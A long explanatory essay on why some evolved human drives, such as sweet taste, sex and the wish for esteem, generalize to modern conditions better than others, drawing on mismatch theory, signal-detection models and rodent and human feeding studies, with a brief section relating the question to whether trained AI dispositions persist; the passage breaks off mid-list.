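# Which features predicted whether an evolved human drive generalized to modern conditions

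## Drives, triggers and what it means to generalize

An evolved drive, such as hunger, thirst or the wish to be admired, is an inherited motivation that makes some outcomes rewarding or aversive. Human drives evolved among hunter-gatherers who lived in small groups of kin, but nearly everyone now lives differently. Thirst still gets people to drink when they need water, while the taste for sweet things has become a less dependable guide to what they need to eat.

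Sweetness was once a good guide to food. Ripe fruit and honey are sweet and full of energy, so foragers who liked them ate better than those who did not. But the tongue's sweet receptor, described in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), responds to saccharin, aspartame and sucralose as well as to sugars. Such sweeteners "have no nutritional value", as the World Health Organization's nutrition director put it in Health Policy Watch's *Artificial Sweeteners Do Not Help to Control Weight*. A person who drinks a diet cola gets the sweetness and almost none of the energy. Yet diet sodas have never won a major share of the drinks market, according to *Evidence that human oral glucose detection involves a sweet taste pathway*. Nobody is sure why, though taste experiments offer some clues.

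The wish for esteem seems to have generalized better. Psychologists call what people seek here status, which Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give. For *Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues, 2020), 2,751 people in 14 countries rated 240 acts, traits and events from −4 to +4 for their effect on a person's standing. Foragers had no universities, yet acceptance at a prestigious one came third, at 2.95, compared with 3.05 for being a trusted group member and 2.56 for bravery in the face of danger. The raters were in their early twenties on average, an age when university matters a lot, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but it is still striking that university acceptance scored close to being trusted by one's group.

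Online reputation is newer still. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 users of Instagram and three discussion forums. People posted again sooner when "likes" had been arriving at a higher rate, much as a laboratory rat presses a lever faster when food comes more often. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, a model of reward learning fitted the timing of posts better than a model without learning. The researchers also varied the rate of likes in an experiment with 176 participants and confirmed that it changed behaviour. It is disputed whether a stranger's like amounts to esteem in any sense that mattered to a forager.

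### Why a drive evolved and what sets it off

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. In the simplest sense, fitness is the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives the example of peppered moths, which birds pick off tree trunks. Suppose each light-coloured moth in a sooty city has 300 offspring, of which 1 percent survive to breed. Its fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene for dark wings hides its carriers better against the soot, which raises survival to 1.33 percent and fitness to about 4. If the two types start out equally common, dark moths make up almost 90 percent of the population seven generations later. Biologists often use inclusive fitness, which also counts the copies of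 a gene that reach the next generation because its carriers helped relatives who share it.

Natural selection doesn't require a moth to want dark wings or a person to want descendants. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished the ultimate causes of a behaviour, the advantages that explain why it evolved, from its proximate causes, the mechanisms that produce it now. In an example from *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, cravings and the sight of food are proximate causes of unhealthy eating. The survival value that a hearty appetite once had is an ultimate cause.

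Applied to drives, Mayr's distinction separates the *target* from the *trigger*. The target is the result for which selection favoured the drive, which for sweet taste is nourishment. The trigger is the signal that sets the drive off or satisfies it, which here is sweetness on the tongue. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) writes such mechanisms as if–then rules: if food tastes sweet, then eat it at once. The rule does not mention calories, and for most of human history it did not need to, because sweetness and calories came together.

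A drive *misfires* when something triggers or satisfies it without delivering the target. Diet cola is a clear example because it tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Ordinary cola is a less clear example, although sugar is the case people usually cite. It supplies the energy that its sweetness signals, and the harm comes from the quantity. Whether that counts as a misfire depends on whether we take the target to be energy or a diet that keeps the eater healthy.

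The choice of target therefore matters a good deal, and it is easy to pick one that makes a drive look successful. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, points out that modern people are very well adapted to watching short videos on their phones, if that is the target. The blogger proposes counting only targets that had a durable link to reproduction in ancestral conditions. Not starving meets this test, and status probably does too. But Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, concedes that "status" may simply describe whichever parts of ancestral rank-seeking survived.

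### Mismatch

Biologists and psychologists speak of evolutionary mismatch when an organism lives in conditions that differ in some important way from those its ancestors adapted to. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, specifies which differences matter by using the philosopher Karen Neander's idea of a selected effect, the effect of a trait that explains why selection favoured it. For Cofnas, an environment is mismatched to a trait when it has changed so that the trait can no longer produce its selected effect, or produces it less well. A drive's selected effect is what the previous paragraphs called its target. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) argue against defining a trait's function as its selected effect, though they grant that this is the most widely accepted account of its kind.

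The definition is deliberately neutral about harm. Lloyd, Wilson and Sober had earlier restricted mismatch to changes with bad consequences, but Cofnas objects that a change can stop a trait from working and still leave the animal better off. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats that are useless in a place without cats, where the mice do very well. The neutral definition is worth keeping because it lets one say that contraception stops the sex drive from producing its selected effect without saying that contraception is bad for anyone.

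Cofnas sorts mismatches into four types by the point at which things go wrong:

- The trait fails to develop properly. Thalidomide in the womb stops arms and hands from forming.
- The trait develops but does not work. Light moths on soot-darkened bark are as light as ever, and birds find them.
- The organism misreads its surroundings. A jackdaw that a human has reared will court humans when it matures.
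- The organism's responses no longer add up to the right result. A cat in a flat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish, so that the parts of hunting come apart.

Most of the human misfires in the literature are misreadings, and Cofnas distinguishes two kinds that help separate the two colas. Refined sugar is a supernormal stimulus, meaning a familiar signal at an unfamiliar strength, while sugar-free sweetened food gives the familiar signal but is the wrong kind of object. Pornography can be both a supernormal stimulus and the wrong kind of object.

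### Three yardsticks

People who argue over whether a drive "still works" in new conditions are often measuring different things. A drive can hold up in *persistence*, meaning people still act on it, in *function*, meaning it still delivers its target, or in *fitness*, meaning it still raises the number of descendants its bearer leaves.

Few would deny that the sex drive persists, but it shows how far persistence can diverge from other kinds of generalization. The blogger dynomight scored seven human drives from 0 to 10 for how strongly modern people pursue them compared with their ancestors. The search for mates got 8, status 10, parenting 7, and physiological needs 9.5, with half a point off for the modern diet. The average was 8.2. dynomight admits to having made the numbers up, and they measure only persistence.

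If the function of sexual desire is conception, then contraception and pornography make it misfire on an enormous scale. A commenter in *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status*, a discussion of Tyre's post, quotes a passage saying that human brains "don't perform a check for reproductive efficacy" before they grant sexual pleasure. Sotala replies that this expects too much of one drive, since desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. People also want children for their own sake and want to look after them, and they limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. On this view, sexual desire is one of a larger set of motives that still lead people to weigh children against other goods, much as they always did. That is a fair point about the whole set, but the sex drive taken alone now fails to deliver conception most of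 the time, because people have arranged to have sexual pleasure without it.

Low birth rates don't show that the sex drive has stopped increasing fitness, though many writers treat them as proof that it has. Birth rates in developed countries have fallen below replacement level, as Yong and colleagues note, but people with no sexual desire at all might have even fewer children. Settling the question requires records that compare individuals. The fall in births does show that pursuing sex is very different from maximizing descendants. For example, dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children. Hardly any men envy him, though by the standard of fitness almost all of them should.

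So two writers can disagree about whether the sex drive generalized to modern life and both be right, if they judge it by different standards. Anyone who claims that a drive generalized needs to state the standard they used.

### Four features that might make the difference

Four features of a drive are candidates for explaining why some hold up better than others.

*Abstractness of target* is the degree to which a drive pursues a concept that takes many changing forms rather than a single sensory pattern. Esteem is among the most abstract human goals. Anderson and colleagues observe that athletic ability earns it in a sports team but not among engineers, and they cite a university research group in which technical skill brought status but income did not. Tyre similarly argues that nobody can list sights and sounds that people want in place of prestige itself.

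*Lifetime learning* is what an individual learns after birth about what counts as, or leads to, the thing they want. Sexual aversion between siblings depends on it. Children can't detect shared genes directly, so they go by who grew up in the same home and, for older siblings, by which infants their mother cared for. Learning made this drive flexible, but it also meant the drive could fail when those cues were missing. Cofnas reports that brothers and sisters who grow up apart often develop no such aversion, even when they know they are related.

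*Social reinforcement* is the approval, disapproval, reward or punishment from others that strengthens or weakens a drive's expression. For example, dynomight would expect to want children less in a culture that thought babies gauche, and more in one that saw them as the purpose of life. This is introspection, but most readers will recognize it.

*Tie to perception* is how directly a fixed sensory pattern triggers the drive, without any check on the result. Much of male sexual attraction works this way. Tyre notes that a man who finds a woman attractive does not find her less attractive after learning that she is infertile.

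These features are not fully independent. Steven Byrnes, who writes on the neuroscience of social instincts, argues in the discussion of Tyre's post that the genome builds in something simpler than a concept of status, roughly a pleasure in believing that other people like you, and that learning supplies the rest. If he is right, esteem is abstract largely because of learning during a person's lifetime. Esteem is also heavily learned, strongly reinforced by other people and only loosely tied to any one sight or sound, while sweet taste is nearly the opposite on every count, so comparing the two cannot show which feature affected generalization. That requires mixed cases such as sibling aversion, which relies on learning but responds to a simple cue.

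### Why AI researchers ask

AI systems, too, are trained in one set of conditions and used in others. Developers might reward a model for honesty on tasks they can check, then give it new tools, harder work and less supervision. dynomight asks, "Will it keep doing what you want after circumstances change?" Human evolution is the best-known precedent, and for years writers on AI safety cited contraception as evidence that the answer is no. Tyre offered status as a counterexample. If some feature of a drive predicts whether it survives such a change, the same feature might predict which *dispositions* of a trained model (stable tendencies such as refusing to deceive) survive a *capability gain* (an increase in what the model can do through scale, further training or better tools). The comparison has serious critics and may not carry over at all.

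A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acquires its dispositions in stages. In *pretraining* it learns to predict the next word or word-fragment in a vast body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. *Midtraining* continues with document-style text that developers have chosen for some purpose, which can include essays or stories about how an AI should behave. *Fine-tuning*, as the term is used here, trains the model on examples of the behaviour developers want, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or an automatic process scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers vary the order and sometimes repeat a stage, so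 a disposition instilled in one stage lasts only if later training doesn't remove it.

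## Why each feature might matter in theory

Genes influence what people want by helping to build their brains, and they do much of this before the brain has learned anything about the world. A newborn has taste receptors for sugar but no concept of admiration. It is therefore much easier to explain how a child could inherit a liking for sweetness than how one could inherit a wish to be admired.

### Fixed signals and learned concepts

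In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner illustrates the difficulty with an engineering problem. Suppose an engineer wants to build an AI that values trees. After training, the AI will have some internal concept of a tree, but nobody can tell beforehand which parts of the network will hold it or in what form. So before training, the engineer can't write a program that reads from the network how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly.

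Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. Human concepts probably form in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and Turner thinks its connections are more or less random at first. Even the broad area that processes language differs from person to person. If the concept of death has no predictable location, genes can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner and someone else's higher status.

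Sensory signals don't have this problem because they arrive at predictable places. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina, and have it trigger reward. The sweet receptor is an even simpler case.

Concepts might also form in predictable places relative to one another. If everyone learns edges first, then shapes, then people, the concept of a person might always end up at the same distance from the others. Turner's counterexample is people blind from birth, whose brains divide up their work very differently. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others. This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on one location, but a weaker one against several redundant circuits, some of them driven by voices or touch. Turner accepts that evolution might have found another design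 but thinks it unlikely. Turner first put the probability that genes access several such mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3 percent after reading about a 1950s dispute over instinct. In that dispute, Konrad Lorenz called the pecking of chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman objected that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg.

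Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- The problem of locating learned concepts has a solution that AI developers could use, and evolution found it.
- Evolution solved the problem in some way that AI developers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly address most of the interesting things that go on in a human mind.

Turner favours the last. The claim is only that genes don't directly wire in motives such as a fear of death or a wish for status. Genes could still produce these motives by setting up simple rewards and a way of learning from them.

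The argument also differs from a more familiar one about the size of the genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that the genome holds far too little information to specify the wiring of an arbitrary brain circuit, although animals are born with extensive abilities. Compact rules for growing circuits could get around that limit but not Turner's, because even a much larger genome could not specify where to find a concept that has no fixed location.

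Two replies try to show how genes could access concepts anyway. In one, a comment on Turner's post, the researcher Jan Kulveit points out that animals had elaborate systems to regulate their bodies long before they had a cortex. The cortex receives signals about the state of the body and learns to predict them, so its concepts become linked to the older circuits as they form. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. Kulveit's example shows that a thought can set off an old reaction, which is compatible with Turner's argument. It doesn't show how reliably the right thoughts become linked to these reactions.

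Jacob Cannell, another commenter, had suggested a mechanism for attaching them. A crude inborn detector picks out roughly the right thing early in life, and the brain learns a better concept from those examples, which replaces the detector. A chick starts by following any large moving object nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and ends up following her in particular. If this is right, a drive is most vulnerable to strange conditions while the concept is forming. The aversion between siblings fits this account, since it depends on who was in the home during childhood.

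Steven Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) describes the difficulty as a symbol grounding problem. In his example, an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. The insult hurts, presumably because of inborn circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem, two evolutionarily old parts of the brain. But Byrnes learned his concepts of Rita, politics and conversational hints during his lifetime, so it is unclear how inborn circuits could respond to them. He rejects "the brain learns the connection" as an answer, because learning needs some signal of when it is correct.

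Byrnes's proposed answer, described in Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, involves two sets of circuits. Inborn circuits respond to simple things such as faces, sudden movement or a touch. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, receive input from the learned part of the brain and learn to predict what the inborn circuits are about to do. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the rest weaken. In time, the thought of a blunder in front of an admired scientist can produce shame, even though no inborn circuit represents scientists. Byrnes's latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), adds detail about which brain regions might do each job. The theory explains how such learning could work, but researchers have yet to confirm most of the specific circuits.

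These accounts give abstract drives one clear advantage, because a learned concept can change as the world does. A person who grows up among engineers learns what an engineer's admiration looks like without any genetic change. Wanting esteem also doesn't necessarily distort a person's concept of it. Byrnes argued in an older post, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, that if reward trained perception directly, anyone who enjoyed ocean views would start to see them everywhere. Learning from failed predictions avoids this wishful thinking. Byrnes has since warned that he may not endorse the whole post, but the idea would explain how someone who longs for esteem can still notice that applause is sarcastic.

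An abstract drive might still fail to generalize. If its reward ultimately comes from a simple signal, a good enough imitation of that signal could satisfy the drive without delivering the target. And if Turner is right, almost all abstract drives should also be learned, so a test of abstractness has to compare drives that all depend heavily on learning but differ in how abstract their targets are.

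### A rule for responding to cues

The effect of a close tie to perception can be worked out more exactly. Imagine an animal that keeps meeting items of two kinds, good and bad, which it can only partly tell apart. It perceives some cue, such as a colour or a taste, and either accepts the item or rejects it. In the version that Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, use, accepting a good item brings a benefit *b*, accepting a bad one costs *c*, and rejecting is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that an item with this cue is good, accepting pays on average when

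*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0

The probability *p* depends on how common good items are and on how much more often they produce the cue than bad items do. Writing *g* for the share of items that are good, Bayes' rule turns the condition into

p(cue | good) / p(cue | bad) > (*c* × (1 − *g*)) / (*b* × *g*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 5 means that good items produce this cue five times as often as bad ones. The right side is a threshold, and the animal does best by accepting an item whenever the ratio exceeds it.

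Suppose that 90 percent of the items in the ancestral environment were good, and that an animal gained 10 units by accepting a good item and lost 2 by accepting a bad one. It should accept an item if the cue is at least (2 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.9), or about 0.022, times as common among good items as among bad ones. That means accepting an item even when its cue is 40 times as common among bad items. Now suppose conditions change so that only 30 percent of items are good and accepting a bad one loses 6 units. The threshold rises to (6 × 0.7) / (10 × 0.3), or 1.4, so the animal should accept only items whose cues are at least 1.4 times as common among good items as among bad ones.

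An animal that keeps its old threshold will accept almost everything. For a concrete case, let the cue follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 among good items and 0 among bad ones. In the new conditions the two thresholds perform as follows:

| Threshold | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Average payoff per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (0.022) | 99.8% | 82% | −0.44 |
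| New (1.4) | 80% | 12% | +1.88 |

The old rule now does worse than refusing all food, but it used to be nearly optimal. It yielded 8.82 per item, compared with 8.80 for accepting everything without looking and 9.00 for an animal that never made a mistake. A more careful check could have added at most 0.18 per item, so it offered very little selective advantage.

In this example, the mix of items and the consequences of mistakes have changed, but the cue is as informative as before. A convincing fake instead changes the left side of the rule, the likelihood ratio. Once manufacturers can sweeten things that contain no energy, sweetness becomes nearly as common among bad items as among good ones, and its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. A ratio of 1 is well above the old threshold but below the new one, so an animal that could judge only by sweetness would do best to refuse.

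A fake is less likely to satisfy a drive that depends on more than one cue. If two cues are independent among good items and among bad ones, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a fake tastes exactly like real food, which gives a ratio of 1, but leaves the eater hungry, which happens a tenth as often after real food as after the fake. The combined ratio is 0.1, compared with 1 for a drive tied to taste alone. A ratio of 0.1 still clears the lax ancestral threshold, but it would fall below a properly adjusted one.

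A close tie to perception should cause trouble only when somebody can easily produce the signal without the target, meaning what the drive evolved to secure. Thirst responds to fixed signals in the body, such as the concentration of the blood. That simplicity alone is no reason to expect thirst to fail, because people ordinarily dilute their blood by drinking something that contains water.

### Cheap mistakes as a rival explanation

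The threshold depends only on the harm from a mistake, the benefit of a correct response and how common good items are, not on any of the four features. In the example, it rose 63-fold, by a factor of 21 because the mix of items changed and a factor of 3 because mistakes became more harmful. A drive whose mistakes used to be rare and do little harm should therefore have a low threshold, and misfire often once mistakes become common or harmful, regardless of how abstract its target is or how much of it people learn. If sweet taste misfires more than the wish for esteem, the reason might be that a forager lost almost nothing by biting into a disappointing fruit.

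Defensive drives follow the same logic, except that the response is to flee or hide. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, then fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 alarms are false even though the system is working properly. Such a drive will often respond to harmless things that resemble a threat.

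False alarms may also become more harmful. *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms* (Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, 2017) models prey that gain a unit of energy in each period of foraging, lose one in each period of hiding, and reproduce once they have enough. It then adds a harmless newcomer, such as an ecotourist, that looks somewhat like a predator, while the prey keep their old thresholds for hiding. More prey die, although the newcomers kill none and none starve. Unnecessary hiding uses up their reserves, so they have to forage when real predators are about.

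Using a similar model, Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019) found in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* that prey can be more susceptible to unfamiliar predators if they evolved where reliable cues made danger easy to recognize. A cue may have been reliable only because nothing in the old environment imitated it. Real animals also have more than two choices, and *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) extends the rule to cover approaching, avoiding or ignoring something new.

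The rule treats each decision as if it were the only one, which is an important weakness. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled prey that must decide repeatedly whether to flee. The simple rule implies that prey should flee more readily where predators are common. In the repeated version they should often flee less readily there, because an animal that flees all the time runs out of food and has to take greater risks later. Adding a constant risk of death from other causes makes wariness first rise and then fall as predators become more common. The same could happen with food, since an animal that refuses nearly everything may starve, in which case refusal is not worth 0. This doesn't justify a threshold of 0.022 in a world of fakes, but 1.4 is right only for an animal that can survive without the food it refuses.

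Any test of the four features has to account for mistakes that did little harm. Ideally, it would compare drives whose mistakes harmed our ancestors about equally. Nobody can measure that harm precisely, but it can often be ranked roughly. For example, eating a bland fruit did less harm than eating a poisonous one.

### What learning can and can't correct

Lifetime learning seems an obvious remedy for an outdated drive, and under some conditions it is one. In the simplest model of reward learning, a person expects some value *V* from an option, receives a reward *r*, and moves the expectation part of the way towards what they got:

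new *V* = *V* + α × (*r* − *V*)

Here α is the learning rate. A person with α = 0.2 who drinks diet cola for the first time might expect a value of 1 because it is sweet. If the brain's reward depends on energy, *r* is close to 0 and the expectation falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and to about 0.11 after ten drinks. A higher learning rate would make it fall faster. If the reward depends on sweetness, *r* is 1 and the expectation stays at 1 whatever the learning rate.

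Learning corrects a drive if the reward reflects the target and arrives soon enough for the learner to connect it with the right action. Byrnes's sketch of how small children might lose their fear of strangers meets both conditions. An inborn detector registers an unfamiliar adult and triggers fear. The stranger stays, plays and does nothing bad, so other circuits begin to signal safety. Within a few meetings, the child's brain predicts safety as soon as this person appears, and the fear fades. Byrnes offers this as an exercise, not an established account, but it shows how minutes of good feedback could correct a crude trigger.

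Sherratt and O'Neill tested learning of this kind with 36 volunteers, who each saw 50 circles in shades of grey and chose whether to accept them. Accepting a good circle earned a point, and accepting a bad one lost a point. The researchers didn't tell the volunteers that greyness mattered. A model that gave everyone the best threshold from the start predicted their choices poorly. In the most successful model, volunteers were more likely to accept a circle the more their experience suggested it would earn a point. The conditions were ideal for learning because the feedback was immediate and concerned the points the volunteers wanted.

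Volunteers who rejected a circle never found out what it was. Similarly, a person who avoids every dog collects no evidence about friendly dogs. Learning should correct a misplaced appetite more easily than a misplaced fear, because someone who accepts too much discovers the mistake, while someone who rejects too much may not.

For many drives, feedback about the target comes too late to learn from. As Asterisk explains, an animal that learned only from survival and reproduction would be dead or childless before it had learned much. Inborn rewards therefore attach to intermediate things such as food, warmth and play. This makes learning possible within a lifetime, but it also means that people learn from triggers rather than directly from targets. For example, a can of ordinary cola gives pleasure at once, but no single can does noticeable harm, and any diabetes develops decades later.

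When a drive's trigger no longer tracks its function, a capable learner is worse off because it gets better at finding the trigger. It learns which drink is sweetest, which shop is cheapest and when it is most convenient to go. Similarly, people have learned to use contraception to satisfy the sex drive without reproducing.

Learning can also stop too early. Byrnes describes goslings, which fix on a mother figure between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching and may fix on a boot if no goose is present. In Byrnes's sketch, the circuit involved never updates again, so the drive depends on learning but is afterwards as rigid as an inborn one. Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, add that animals usually respond to cues in a new situation as they did in the old one, so they have to survive their early mistakes before they can learn from them.

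### When approval steadies a drive and when it diverts one

Other people can supply some of the feedback that a person's own experience doesn't. A child who has never eaten a poisonous berry can learn from a parent's alarm, and so benefit from other people's mistakes. Disapproval also comes within seconds, whereas malnutrition takes months to develop. If Byrnes is right that people have an inborn drive to be liked or admired, approval is itself a reward and can add to whatever else an action brings.

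Social approval can correct a drive or make its error worse, depending on which action it rewards. Suppose a meal that delivers the target feels worth 5 to the eater, and one that delivers only the trigger feels worth 7. Without approval, the eater picks the second. If the family's approval adds 3 to the first, the totals are 8 and 7, and the eater picks the first. If friends give the same approval to the second instead, the totals are 5 and 10, and the eater prefers the second even more strongly than before.

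How other people's approval affects a drive depends largely on what those people can see and what they want. Grandparents who visit every week can tell whether the children are thriving and want them to, so their approval should steady a parent's drive to care for children. Strangers online see only photographs, so their approval may divert that drive towards taking better photographs. An employer who praises long hours might weaken the drive without intending to.

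Social reinforcement should nearly always make whatever people approve of more persistent, but it should improve function only when their approval follows the target. It should also make people in the same group change together, because a fashion influences thousands of people in the same way, while people who learn the wrong lessons from their own experience may each learn different ones. Neighbouring groups with similar incomes and technology could therefore end up pursuing the same drive quite differently.

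Approval can also stop people from correcting mistakes. If a group punishes anyone who tries a food, its members will never discover that the food is safe. The grey circles posed the same problem, except that here the group rejects the food for everyone.

### What the four features predict

Each prediction below assumes that the drives under comparison had similar ancestral costs of error. Otherwise cheap mistakes could produce the same pattern.

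| Feature | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractness of target | Among drives that depend on learning to a similar degree, those with more abstract targets keep their function better, because the concept changes with the world. | Heavily learned drives lose their function equally often whether their targets are abstract or concrete. |
| Tie to perception | A drive with a fixed sensory trigger loses function where people can cheaply produce the signal without the target, and keeps it where the two still go together. | Such drives keep their function amid plentiful fakes, or drives that also check the result misfire just as often. |
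| Lifetime learning | Experience improves function when feedback on the target is fast and clear. When only the trigger is rewarding, experience makes people better at obtaining the trigger. | Misfires persist despite fast, clear feedback on the target, or fade with experience when no such feedback arrives. |
| Social reinforcement | Approval increases the persistence of whatever it rewards. It improves function only when those who approve can see the target and care about it. | Changes in approval leave behaviour as it was, or approval of mere outward signs protects function equally well. |

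## Laboratory experiments on food, threat and disgust

Sugar tastes sweet and supplies energy, so researchers can't tell by watching someone drink ordinary cola which of the two keeps them drinking. In a laboratory, they can offer sweetness without energy, or energy to an animal that can't taste it. They have run comparable experiments on fear and disgust. Such experiments are the most direct evidence of what a drive does when its trigger (here, sweetness) is present without its target (energy), or the target without the trigger.

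### Sweetness without sugar

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues found in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008) that mice that can't taste sweetness, because they lack a working *Trpm5* gene, still come to prefer sugar water to plain water. The preference appeared within about ten minutes, according to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*. Ordinary mice also preferred water containing sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, to plain water, but the mutant mice never did. Sugar also raised dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in a part of the mutant mice's brains where tasty food usually raises it, so something other than taste was making sugar rewarding.

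Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, traced the effect to the gut. They let nine ordinary mice choose between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations mice find about equally attractive. At first the mice drank both at similar rates, but after two days they drank almost only glucose. Mice without sweet receptors also switched to glucose.

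Glucose in the intestine activates certain cells of the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, and these cells excite others in the brainstem. Sweetener in the intestine activated fewer than 1 percent of the vagal cells that responded to glucose. To test whether this circuit causes the preference for sugar over sweetener, the researchers silenced the brainstem cells in six mice. These mice still chose either sweet drink over water, but they kept drinking as much sweetener as sugar. In another experiment, the researchers modified eight mice so that a drug would switch the brainstem cells on. Offered two artificially sweetened drinks, these mice chose the less sweet one 18 percent of the time. After two days with the drug in that drink, they chose it 61 percent of the time. Unmodified mice went from 19 to 21 percent.

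A mouse gets two signals from sugar. Sweetness on the tongue makes a drink attractive at once, and glucose in the gut leads the mouse to learn which drink to return to. This limits how far a sweetener can replace sugar. A diet drink is attractive at first, but its flavour gradually loses value because no glucose follows. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao, 2012) found that taste alone could induce a preference and raise consumption, but was a much weaker reward than taste with nutrition. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that mice will even prefer sucralose to sugar if researchers supply the missing reward by activating dopamine cells with light.

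The gut signal is only another trigger, though. Tan and colleagues tested a molecule that closely resembles glucose but can't be used by the body for energy. Five mice came to prefer it to sweetener, much as other mice had come to prefer glucose. Fructose, which does supply energy, did not create a preference. The circuit evidently responds to molecules that fit a particular glucose transporter in the gut wall, whether or not they contain usable calories. De Araujo and colleagues had attributed their result to calories, but they used table sugar, which is half glucose, so the glucose molecule itself could account for at least some of the effect.

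The gut circuit still distinguishes sugar from artificial sweeteners, partly because nobody yet sells a sweetener that activates it well. Tan and colleagues suggest developing one that activates both this circuit and the tongue's sweet receptor, in the hope of moderating people's desire for sugar. If it worked, diet drinks might finally replace sugary ones, and the taste for sweetness would misfire more thoroughly than it does now.

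Researchers still disagree about how the gut signals the brain. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, found that the preference requires certain cells in the gut lining. But *Learning of food preferences*, a review, lists several studies in which animals learned to prefer glucose-paired flavours even after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm, so there may be more than one route from gut to brain. There is strong evidence in mice that some check occurs after swallowing, which matters more to whether drives generalize than the route does.

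The evidence in people is thinner. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* (2025) describes a brain-scanning experiment in which participants couldn't tell sucrose from sucralose at matched sweetness, yet only sucrose activated dopamine regions in the midbrain. *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* (2026) reports that people who expected sugar found an artificially sweetened drink more pleasant, and that their midbrains responded to it more strongly. In *The Impact of Caloric and Non-Caloric Sweeteners on Food Intake*, eighteen men had a standard meal with one of three drinks and went to a buffet four hours later. They ate about as much there after an artificially sweetened drink (917 kilocalories) as after water (942), and less after a sugary drink (791).

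Tan and colleagues think the gut circuit may explain why four decades of artificial sweeteners have done little to reduce sugar consumption. That is plausible, but mice choosing between two bottles aren't exposed to prices or advertising, which may also affect how much sugar people consume. According to *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026), the rodent findings don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

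### Too much real food

A check for glucose can stop an animal from settling for a substitute that lacks it, but does not protect against eating too much real sugar, which contains glucose. The best evidence on overeating comes from trials in which researchers supply all the food.

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults in a hospital research unit for four weeks. Each participant spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two on unprocessed food, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets contained about the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. The researchers served participants twice as much as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. Participants ate 508 more kilocalories a day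 on the ultra-processed diet, and they gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

An ancient appetite for sweet and fatty foods explains these results poorly. Participants ate slightly less sugar on the ultra-processed diet, 93 grams a day compared with 97, although far more of it was added sugar. They also did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, though with 20 people the trial could easily have missed a small difference.

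Hall and colleagues discuss three other possible causes:

- **Speed.** People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by 17 kilocalories a minute, perhaps because soft food needs little chewing. They may have swallowed more before they began to feel full.
- **Energy density.** The researchers matched the diets by dissolving fibre in the drinks that came with the ultra-processed meals. Leaving drinks aside, the ultra-processed food had about 85 percent more energy per gram, and drinks do little to make people feel full.
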